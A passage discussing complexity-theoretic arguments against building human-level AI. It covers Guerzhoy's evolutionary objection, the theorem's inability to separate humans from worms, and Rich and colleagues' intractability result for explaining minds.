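Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. If no physical process can produce beings with human-level language in a reasonable time, it is hard to explain how the Earth did. Either P equals NP, or we are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Such an accident isn't impossible, given the observation selection effect, but it is a lot to accept for the sake of the argument. The objection works best against the broad claim that making human-level minds is intractable. It works less well against the theorem, which is about imitating a given set of human behaviours, because evolution never had to do that.

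Human-level AI doesn't have to imitate them either, since a machine can also learn from rewards for correct results. So even a corrected version of the theorem would rule out only one way to build it.

The theorem also wouldn't separate humans from worms. Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with photographs in the proof, and replacing it with worm behaviour would likewise leave the proof unchanged. The only difference is the size of the situations, because a worm responds to much simpler surroundings than a person does. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical when $n$ is small. But the theorem gives no value of $n$ at which learning stops being practical, so it can't show that worms are on the easy side and people on the hard side.

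Other results of this kind are about explaining minds, not building them. Patricia Rich and her co-authors de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij modelled the task of cognitive scientists as inferring, from a system's behaviour, the processes that could plausibly produce it, and found that this too is intractable in general. Their model applies to human and animal behaviour alike. If the result holds for real scientists and real animals, it helps explain why even a worm is so hard to understand, but it doesn't limit what engineers can build without that understanding.
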